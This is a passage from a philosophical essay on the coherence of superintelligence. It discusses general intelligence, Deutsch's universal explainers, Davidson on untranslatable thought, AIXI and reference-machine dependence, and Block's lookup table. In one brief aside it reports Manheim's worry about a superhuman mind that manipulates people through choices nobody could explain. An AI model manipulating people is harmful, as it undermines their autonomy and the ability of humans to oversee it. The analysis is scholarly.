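3. Therefore, unless something prevents systems from using these capacities, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

Let G(*x*) be the amount of a capacity that system *x* has, and G′(*x*) the largest amount in any system that *x* could create. G is self-amplifying if humans can create something with more G than they have, and if every later increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. For example, if programming ability is self-amplifying and humans can build a system with 1.1 times their own ability, that system can build one with at least 1.1 times its own, and so on. After *n* generations the ability is at least 1.1^*n* times the human level, so it is more than 100 times the human level by the forty-ninth generation.

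This avoids a scale for intelligence but needs one for G, and that scale must give meaning to ratios such as "1.1 times the ability". Programming is also a bundle of skills, so the problem of how to weight them returns in a smaller form. It is easier to handle than the same problem for intelligence, because the argument can use any narrower capacity that helps to increase itself.

The result also falls short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unless G brings improvement in virtually all domains. A machine might become a superb programmer and stay a poor diplomat. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and regards the strength of the correlations as an open question. He points out that G need not improve H in the same machine, as long as better programmers are better at building machines with H. A poor diplomat might therefore still build a good one. The outcome could then be a group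 of specialists, which Genewein and colleagues would accept as a single ASI.

### Human level as a stage

The difficulties with ranking are clearest in disputes over "general" and "human-level" intelligence. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis argued that a brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

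Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that with finite time, memory and attention, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since programs that play far better are now fairly easy to write. It is more useful to compare minds with these limits in view, because if two systems could both learn anything given unlimited time and memory, any difference in their intelligence has to show up in what they do with limited amounts.

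None of this counts against superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead for a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". Such a system would still dominate humans, though in what it can learn rather than what it can already do. They also argue, as Kelly does, that a specialised machine will usually beat a general one, so the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But a superintelligence only has to beat humans, and a general machine could outperform every person in every domain even if a specialised program beat it in each one.

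A second dispute began in February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson's account for the University of California lists their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that we don't require the third of individual humans. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they conceded any exact threshold is arbitrary, but thought there were still clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

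Others disagreed strongly. Weeks before, Hassabis had said at Davos that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune 2026). In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article that high test scores do not amount to general intelligence, which originally meant flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter called "human intelligence" incoherent and compared it with "game", which Wittgenstein thought no single definition could capture. Another answered that a concept can lack an agreed definition without being incoherent. The example of games favours this answer, since people can say true things about games without an agreed definition.

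*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that nobody can settle in public whether AGI has arrived until the people who claim it has specify their definition, the humans they are comparing it with, the range of tasks and the rule for certifying success. The systems of early 2026 resembled the uneven machine in the table of marks, so two people could have agreed about every mark a system received and still disagreed about whether it had reached the human level. They would have had much less to disagree about if the system had resembled the even machine.

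Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a lesson for testing. If abilities are uneven, one absurd mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks high general intelligence, and a brilliant IQ score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. (Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they are stupid.)

Unevenness also undermines the common picture in which AI first reaches the human level and then passes it. Suppose machines overtake humans at mathematics in year 1, at medicine and law in year 5, at negotiation in year 10 and at understanding everyday scenes in year 25. Whether they reach the human level before year 25 depends on how much weight each ability is given. By year 25 they have had 24 years to improve at mathematics since overtaking humans, so the first machine to match humans at everything may be far ahead of them at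 nearly everything. Because Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, a superintelligence could exist while humans were still better at a few things, and there might never have been a machine with roughly human abilities in every area.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this point partly from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who notes that today's chatbots would have to become worse at some things to match a normal human. She warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect a humanlike machine to come before superintelligence, as a sign that it is near.

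## Whether a mind beyond human understanding is a coherent idea

Superintelligence can mean a machine that outdoes people at human tasks such as law, medicine and negotiation. Some writers go further and imagine a mind whose thoughts no human could follow, however patiently it explained them. It is harder to tell whether this second idea is coherent, because nobody can give an example of such a thought.

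### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no better or faster at the tasks they can do. The post compares these to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

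Making minds faster or more numerous adds resources to a familiar kind of thinking. Bostrom estimates that electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons. Suppose a copy of a good scientist's mind ran at only a million times human speed. It would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds and finish a forty-year career in 21 minutes. Whether or not this is feasible, the description is easy to understand, because the scientist could have had each thought at normal speed.

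Companies and scientific fields are existing collectives, but people disagree about how much they gain from extra members. One commenter on the post estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed bad organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The disagreement bears on how powerful a collective could become, but both sides can accept that the idea of a collective that far outperforms any existing one makes sense.

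Quality superintelligence is harder to define. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", but doesn't explain that phrase. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. He claims only that such a system could do tasks that humans can't do *in practice*. Many people mean the stronger claim that humans couldn't do them even in principle.

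### Deutsch's argument against limits on understanding

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has made the stronger suggestion. A chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, he wrote, and there may likewise be aspects of reality that human brains can't grasp. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, rejects this, as Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* reports. He holds that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to create any explanation that any mind could create. His case draws on an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School and on his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch*. It runs roughly as follows:

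1. A general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory.
2. Any mind is a physical object, so some program can do whatever that mind does when it understands something.
3. The human brain is a general-purpose computer, so only its speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
4. People can add speed and memory to their brains, using the same technology as any rival.
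5. Therefore humans can in principle understand whatever any mind can understand.

Rees might answer that understanding some things requires special hardware. Deutsch replies by imagining a person born without the part of the brain needed for love. That part affects the rest of the brain only by sending signals and adjusting chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjustments could replace it, and the person could then feel love. He thinks the same would be true of any special hardware needed for advanced physics.

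Being able to run a program does not guarantee understanding it. Anyone with a pencil and enough patience can carry out the steps without any idea of what the program is for. Deutsch's argument therefore needs the further claim that people can grasp the explanation as well as execute the steps. He supports this mostly by insisting that anyone who says something is impossible must explain why. Without an explanation, he told Patel, one could equally claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. He adds that people could understand even a law of nature containing a function nobody can compute, because physicists could write the function down and study its properties without calculating its values.

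Asking for an explanation is reasonable, but the lack of a known limit on human understanding is weak evidence that there is none. Deutsch himself calls his view a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

### What "in principle" leaves out

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they lack software. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn, though nothing about his brain prevents it. He added that even an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons.

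This answer is consistent, but it makes his conclusion much less interesting. If a chimpanzee can understand quantum theory "in principle" because somebody could rewire it, then Rees's example is no longer an example of a limit. It is also unremarkable that humans can understand everything in that sense, since chimpanzees can too. There is still an ordinary difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist, which this use of "in principle" leaves out.

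Time limits how much of a computation a person can follow. A person who carried out one step of a program every second, for sixteen hours a day, would complete about 1.3 billion steps in sixty years. A processor that performs three billion steps a second does as much in under half a second. A person would need about 8,600 such sixty-year periods to follow one hour of the processor's work by hand.

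Memory raises a different problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a universal computer needs infinite memory, and that people can't wipe and reload their brains. The commenter concludes that these quantitative limits restrict which concepts people can entertain, and so amount to a qualitative limit. Paper and libraries weaken this objection, since a theory doesn't have to fit inside one head. But a person who checks a million-line proof one line at a time may learn that it is valid without seeing why the result is true, which Leibniz would have called blind thinking.

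Deutsch can answer that the reader needs more memory. But Bostrom is presumably comparing superintelligence with people roughly as they are now, and a person with enough added hardware to keep up with a superintelligence might well be superintelligent too.

Even if Deutsch is right that people could learn any explanation a machine produced, the scientist running at a million times human speed would still complete some 2,700 years of work every day. If a human expert needed one day to absorb each year's results, a single day's output would take seven and a half years to study. His argument therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence of speed and scale. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine a similar case in which aliens land on Earth with all their knowledge. They write that learning it might take generations, and that some of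 it might not overlap with human knowledge at all.

### Thought that nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that a complete lack of overlap makes sense. His target, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973–74), was the view that different peoples or periods organise the world with concepts so different that one side can't express what the other believes. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he took two conceptual schemes to differ when nobody can translate between the languages that go with them. Applied to an alien or artificial mind, his argument is:

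1. If a mind were wholly beyond human understanding, people could not translate any of its thoughts.
2. People have grounds for calling an activity thought or speech only if they can interpret some of it.
3. Any evidence that they could interpret none of it would therefore also be evidence that it was not thought or speech.
4. So nobody could have grounds for saying that such a mind exists.

Davidson's short argument concerns only evidence, and there may be things for which nobody will ever have evidence. He called it unsatisfactory himself, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of language. His longer argument relies on the concept of truth. Someone who believes in a wholly alien conceptual scheme has to say that its sentences are largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thought we best understand truth in another language through statements such as "*Schnee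 ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white", which work by giving a translation. He concluded that nobody understands what "true but untranslatable" would mean.

An interpreter could give us reason to believe that beings we can't understand have a language. In one of Davidson's examples, humans understand Saturnian, and a Saturnian says that it can translate Plutonian, which humans can't. Davidson argued that we would then start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. But it would be reasonable to believe the Saturnian if it had been reliable about everything else and its predictions of what the Plutonians would do kept coming true.

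People can also recognise a mind by its results. Someone who doesn't understand any of a chess program's moves can still see that it has delivered checkmate. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A person who looks for a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions, but can check the answer with one multiplication, 83 × 97. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can become infeasible, while checking is still easy.

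A defender of Davidson could say that results don't prove thought. Natural selection produced the eye, which no engineer has matched, and nobody believes that natural selection thinks. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "mind". But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour, so a system could count as superintelligent even if Davidson were right to deny that it thinks. This reply still requires that people can recognise the system's successes, as they can with checkmate, a correct factor or a cured patient. If humans couldn't recognise anything a system did as an achievement, they would have no reason to call it intelligent.

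*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011), a textbook summary, notes that Davidson also rejected partial failures of translation. He held that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true by our own standards, because otherwise we can't tell a strange concept from a mistaken belief. This is a weaker objection to quality superintelligence, which doesn't have to be strange in every respect. A machine could agree with us about arithmetic, furniture and the weather, and still have ideas in physics that no human managed to learn.

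### Minds closed to some concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans are already in this position. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. His main example is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. In a 1991 passage quoted in Shanahan's *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he wrote that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from understanding it. He thinks neither introspection nor observation can reveal the link between neurons and experiences, because introspection doesn't show people their neurons and observation doesn't show them experiences.

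This at least offers the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for, though it is much less certain to be correct. McGinn also points out that philosophers keep returning to the same unsatisfactory theories of consciousness, but they might do this because the problem is hard or because they have posed it badly.

McGinn's idea seems coherent, even if he is wrong about consciousness. We can refer to something we can't grasp without contradicting ourselves. "The property that makes a brain conscious" refers to a property by its role, just as "the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100" refers to a digit that nobody knows. McGinn and Deutsch may not disagree, because McGinn is describing the brain as it evolved, while Deutsch allows that people could rebuild it.

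Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues for limits of this kind by analogy. Humans can't give examples of options that humans could never think of, so he writes imaginary memoirs by people who serve ants. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late. The ants can't understand what a farm is. In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus goes on killing the ants.

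Humans have concepts that ants can't acquire, so there is no contradiction in one creature being unable to grasp another's concepts. The ant analogy is weaker evidence that humans could be in the ants' position, because people can ask what a word means, write down half an explanation or build a microscope, and ants can't. Deutsch would say that creatures who can do these things have crossed a threshold beyond which there is nothing they can't understand.

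Conitzer assumes that human brains stay unaltered, and doubts that anyone could be confident that language and culture will bring them to full understanding. He points to quantum physics, which people still don't understand well intuitively after a century. But physicists use the theory to make precise predictions and design devices, so it isn't as far beyond them as an anteater farm is beyond an ant. It may illustrate a milder case, in which people can use and test a theory without ever feeling that they see why it is true.

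### Shanahan's attempt to describe a better mind

Few writers have tried to describe a qualitatively better mind. Shanahan has, and he rightly requires that engineers could not get it by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He begins with infants and many animals, which can't distinguish how things seem from how they are. Older children and adults can, which lets them test hypotheses and discover their own mistakes. Some people then wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything might be an illusion. This leads them to think of the self as sealed off from the world, and to puzzles about consciousness and personal survival that they can't solve or stop thinking about.

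The next stage is a *post-reflective* mind, which would understand these puzzles and no longer be troubled by them. Shanahan finds hints of it in Buddhist writings and in Wittgenstein's later work. He thinks evolution has built the idea of a bounded self so deeply into humans that few, if any, can escape it. A machine might not inherit that idea. He imagines a society of AIs that regularly split and merge, passing on their memories and staying whole just long enough to complete a train of thought. If one of them doubted everything, it would conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, therefore I am".

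The description is definite enough to argue about, but it is doubtful that such a mind would be better than ours. Someone who shares McGinn's view could say that the mind had stopped asking the question without answering it. Bertrand Russell similarly complained that Wittgenstein seemed to have "grown tired of serious thinking". Shanahan also accepts that a human-level AI might become post-reflective. A post-reflective mind might therefore be no better than a person at mathematics or medicine, in which case it would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

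He suggests that this may be the only meaningful idea people can form of a mind that goes beyond human cognitive architecture. If he is right, people can say very little about what quality superintelligence would be like from the inside, though they could still define it by what it achieves.

### Works that no human could appreciate

Defining a mind beyond human understanding by its achievements works only if there is some way to judge them. David Manheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asked whether "heights of creation inaccessible to human minds" are a coherent idea. He observed that superhuman chess is still chess, and people can follow much of it, and that a city too strange for its residents to understand would be a bad city. But he thought a superintelligence might write music that sounds like static to us, and he was unsure whether that music could be a work of genius.

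The writer Gwern replied that there are practical ways to find out whether static has structure, such as testing whether other algorithms can predict or compress it. This is true, and a million digits of pi look random although a short program can print them all. But structure is not enough to make something a masterpiece, since a page filled with the letter A compresses extremely well and has no literary merit.

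Manheim's examples have different standards of success. Medicine succeeds when patients recover, whether or not their doctors know how the drug works, so a machine could be better at medicine in ways that no human can follow. Cities are for their residents, and music, on most views, is for its listeners. By human standards, music that no human can appreciate is not better music. Other machines might admire it, but then the comparison uses their standards. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts. If it means human interest, producing works that no human can appreciate doesn't count towards a machine being superintelligent.

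Gwern also mentioned chess endgame databases, which contain the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Some of their winning lines run to fifty moves and have no short explanation. Manheim answered that these databases are built by exhaustive search, at which a cleverer mind has no special advantage. The method also stops working as problems grow, since ten options at each of fifty steps give 10^50 sequences, too many for any computer to try. He was more concerned about a mind that could find good sequences without trying them all, for instance when manipulating people, and whose choices nobody else could explain.

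### Which forms are coherent

"Beyond human understanding" can mean beyond the understanding of people as they are, or beyond that of any possible human, including people with rebuilt brains. The table applies the five conditions for a usable concept to both meanings, and to speed and collective superintelligence.

| Condition | Speed | Collective | Quality: beyond people as they are | Quality: beyond every possible human |
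|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite content | Yes | Yes | Yes, given a test of understanding | Only if there is a limit on how far a human can change |
| Clear comparison | Yes, by time taken | Yes, by the performance of the whole group | Yes, where success doesn't depend on an audience | Same as for people as they are |
| No contradiction | None known | None known | None known | Contradictory if humans can change without limit |
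| Something would satisfy it, and something would fail it | Yes | Yes | Yes: results that people can check but never learn to explain | Unclear without a limit on change |
| No trivial case | Yes, if it covers the whole human range | Yes, if it must beat existing organisations | Yes, if it covers virtually all domains | Yes |

The qualifications in the last row exclude systems that already exist. A pocket calculator is faster than any human, but only at arithmetic. Large organisations already outperform individuals, which is why the EA Forum definition requires a collective superintelligence to far outstrip any current cognitive system. Endgame databases already produce results that nobody can explain, but only in chess.

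The last column contains a contradiction. If a human can undergo any change and still count as human, then one possible human is an exact copy of the superior mind and understands whatever it understands. No mind could then be beyond every possible human's understanding. Deutsch's conclusion would be true, but for a reason that has little to do with computation or people's actual abilities.

Quality superintelligence relative to people as they are does not have this defect. It is not positively conceivable, because nobody can imagine one of its thoughts in enough detail to picture a definite situation. The idea is still coherent because people can say what such a mind would have to achieve, and because animals that can't acquire human concepts are an example of one mind being beyond another's understanding.

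## Mathematical constructions: the AIXI agent and the lookup table

A definition of superintelligence by what it achieves may still contain a hidden contradiction. One way to rule that out is to define an object that fits the description, just as the number 2 shows that "an even prime number" is consistent. Two such constructions are relevant to superintelligence. AIXI is an ideal agent with the highest possible score on a mathematical measure of intelligence. Ned Block's lookup table holds a sensible reply to everything that anyone could type in a conversation. Nobody could build either one, but an object doesn't have to be buildable to show that a description is consistent.

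### A score for every agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007) collects definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condenses them into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then turns that definition into a formula.

In their framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses the number of heads in a toss of two fair coins and gets a reward if it is right. Suppose the reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and can expect a total of 0.5, while one that always guesses two heads can expect 0.25.

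The agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. It is a rule that chooses an action, perhaps at random, for every possible history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment. It is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, depending on what has happened so far.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, such as 0.5 in the coin game.
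- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight.
- Σ tells us to add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
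- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent reasoners prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an IQ test question is to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong.

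Agents score higher if they do well across many environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them.

### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, the agent that maximises this score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, starting with the weights given above. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 1/2 and assigned the observation a probability of 1/4, while another has a weight of 1/8 and assigned it a probability of 1. Both now have a weight of 1/8, so AIXI treats them as equally likely. It then considers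 every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI has the highest weighted average reward across environments, but it does not get the most reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player keeps the note after answering "yes" and loses it after answering "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but the questioner shoots a player who gives that answer to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

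Unlike Leibniz's fastest motion, AIXI's score is a maximum. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some agent achieves the highest possible score if rewards are bounded, later rewards count for less in a suitable way, and there are finitely many actions and observations. "The most intelligent agent" is therefore a coherent description by this measure. An upper limit of 1 on scores would not be enough to guarantee a maximum, since the series 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on stays below 1 but has no largest member.

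No computer could run AIXI. To find an environment's complexity, a computer would have to identify the shortest program that describes it, and no general method can tell which shorter programs will run forever without producing anything. Even given the complexities, calculating expected rewards would take impractically long.

Leike and Hutter also show that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. None of them reaches that score if the agent's future has no fixed end, so for any computer program there is another with a higher score. In that case there is no most intelligent computer program, just as there is no largest number, although there is a most intelligent agent.

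This also yields a short argument about humans:

1. A computer could in principle reproduce how any given human would act.
2. No computable agent has the maximum score.
3. Computable agents come arbitrarily close to the maximum.
4. Therefore some program has a higher score than any human who has ever lived.

The argument is valid, and most people who deny its conclusion would reject the first premise. But the conclusion is weak, because the program might win by a tiny margin, and its advantage might come from environments nobody cares about. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a human would score, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

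Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the upper end of a continuum of machine intelligence, with AGI and ASI at lower points. Researchers have written algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large model trained to predict internet text may forecast in a similar way to AIXI. They call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and use the score as a theoretical guide, not as a test anyone could run.

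AIXI also differs from a real superintelligence, which would be part of the world it reasoned about. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem.

### Rankings that change with the reference machine

Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. A task that takes one command in one language may take a page of code in another, and similarly the same environment can have different complexities on different machines. The following example has only three environments and two agents.

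| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2625 and B scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65, so B is more intelligent. The agents and their expected rewards in each environment are the same on both machines.

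Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to an environment's complexity. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the difference is negligible when compressing a trillion-bit file, but 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30, which is more than enough to reverse a ranking.

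Leike and Hutter proved that the effect can be as large as one likes. Given an AIXI agent built for one reference machine, one can choose a second reference machine that gives 99 per cent of the weight to a single environment. In that environment, an agent that takes the same first action as AIXI never receives any reward, and an agent that does anything else receives the full reward forever. By the second machine's measure, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while many other agents score at least 0.99. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is also a reference machine by which it scores almost as high as possible.

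An unlucky choice of machine can also make AIXI perform badly at ordinary tasks. For example, its initial weights may amount to a strong belief that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI will then keep to the routine as long as it brings some reward, so it will never discover that the belief is false. If the routine correctly predicts every third digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s and gets the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while someone guessing by coin toss would be right half the time.

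Pure prediction does not have this problem. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), when a sequence follows a computable rule, switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A forecaster sees what happens next regardless of its prediction, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

An obvious objection is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. One proposal was to prefer machines that other machines can easily simulate, but the calculation it relied on has no solution. Another is to require short interpreters to and from a standard machine,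 but someone still has to choose that machine.

The measure is still coherent, because every agent has a definite score once somebody has chosen a reference machine. But the score depends on that choice, so the formula does not provide the single scale of intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubted exists. Choosing between two reference machines raises the same problem as their Model X and Model Y.

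Dominance can't support the ranking either if the comparison covers every computable environment, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all of them. If two agents behave differently, some history leads them to different actions. One computable environment produces this history and then rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. Another does the opposite, so each agent does better than the other in some environment. A claim that a machine dominates humans must therefore be limited to a smaller set of domains.

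The weights are another reason a high score doesn't guarantee superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Suppose that the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect chess would then add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. Medicine and diplomacy are presumably more complex than chess, so an agent could score very close to the maximum and be useless at both. AIXI shows that one precise notion of maximal intelligence is coherent, but this only indirectly supports the coherence of Bostrom's notion.

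### A table of replies

A lookup table bears on Bostrom's definition more directly, because its entries can specify whatever performance the definition requires. Leike and Hutter use a lookup table to show how computable agents can approach AIXI. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the rewards after the tenth step carry less than a thousandth of the total weight. If the environment can respond in only two ways at each step, a table with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries can hold AIXI's first ten actions for every possible history. An agent that follows the table scores within 0.001 of AIXI. Nobody has a general method for working out the entries, but the completed table would be a finite list that any computer could use.

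Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), had imagined a much larger table for the Turing test. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour with at least one party making sensible contributions. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To make the answers convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

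Aunt Bertha's replies would not make the machine superintelligent, but a table could hold better ones. The argument can be set out as follows, for conversations of up to 10,000 characters that begin by naming their subject:

1. There are finitely many such conversations, so there are finitely many tables that specify what to type at each point in them.
2. Suppose each domain has a standard that scores every table, such as the share of patients who recover if they follow its advice. Then in each domain at least one table is unsurpassed, because a finite list of scores always has a highest one.
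3. A single table can combine the entries of the best medical table for conversations about medicine with those of the best legal table for conversations about law, and so on.
4. Therefore some table is unsurpassed in every domain at once.

This table would do at least as well as any human limited to typed messages of the same total length. In some domains it would do far better. It could factorise any 300-digit number immediately, and it would contain a proof of every theorem that has a short enough proof. Logic alone can't settle whether it could greatly exceed the best doctors, because that depends on whether biology allows for much better advice than theirs.

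The third step shows that superhuman abilities in different domains are compatible, as Leibniz's standard requires. They can't conflict in the table, because no entry about law restricts what an entry about medicine may contain. The performance that Bostrom's definition requires is therefore coherent if superhuman performance in each domain is coherent.

Block argues that the method also works beyond typed conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera and pass on a series of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so a table could list a response to each one, and a robot could carry out that response.

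### The size of the table

If the keyboard has 32 symbols, there are 32^10,000, or about 10^15,051, possible conversations of 10,000 characters. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block considers a smaller estimate of 10^1,500 possible conversations, which assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them.

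Storing the table as a branching tree makes it smaller, because the tree needs only one reply for each thing the judge could have typed so far. But if the judge types half of the 10,000 characters, the tree still needs more than 10^7,500 entries. Block suggests a smaller vocabulary and a few tricks to imitate how bored people ramble and miss the point, but he admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

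Block says his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He adds that it might even be compatible with the laws of nature, because matter in some part of the universe could be infinitely divisible. The tapes might then fit inside a human head. This now looks very unlikely, because the Bekenstein bound, which Genewein and colleagues list among the limits on any ASI, restricts how much information a finite region with finite energy can contain.

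A larger universe with the same laws might have enough matter for the table, as it might for the complete list of chess games, but the machine also has to answer in time. If each of the 10^15,051 entries took up one atom, and the atoms were packed as closely as in ordinary solids, light would need about 10^4,991 years to cross the table. The table would also collapse into a black hole long before anyone finished building it. It therefore does not show that superintelligence is physically possible. An argument for that has to describe something much smaller.

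The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers should not dismiss such numbers as a practical detail. Since a big enough table could pass a Turing test of any fixed length, someone who thinks that no program could pass must either be making a claim about efficiency or argue that passing is not enough for thought. The important difference for Aaronson is between resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task and resources that grow much more slowly. If the conversation doubles to 20,000 characters, the number of table entries rises from about 10^15,051 to about 10^30,103, while the work of a program that scales with the square of the length would only quadruple.

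Legg and Hutter keep efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Aaronson's point, however, is about what makes good performance impressive. People hold sensible conversations using brains that weigh about 1.5 kilograms, and the lookup table doesn't explain how anything that small could do so.

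### Whether the table is intelligent

Block described the table in order to show that it is not intelligent. By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that one person may have more of than another. His argument is:

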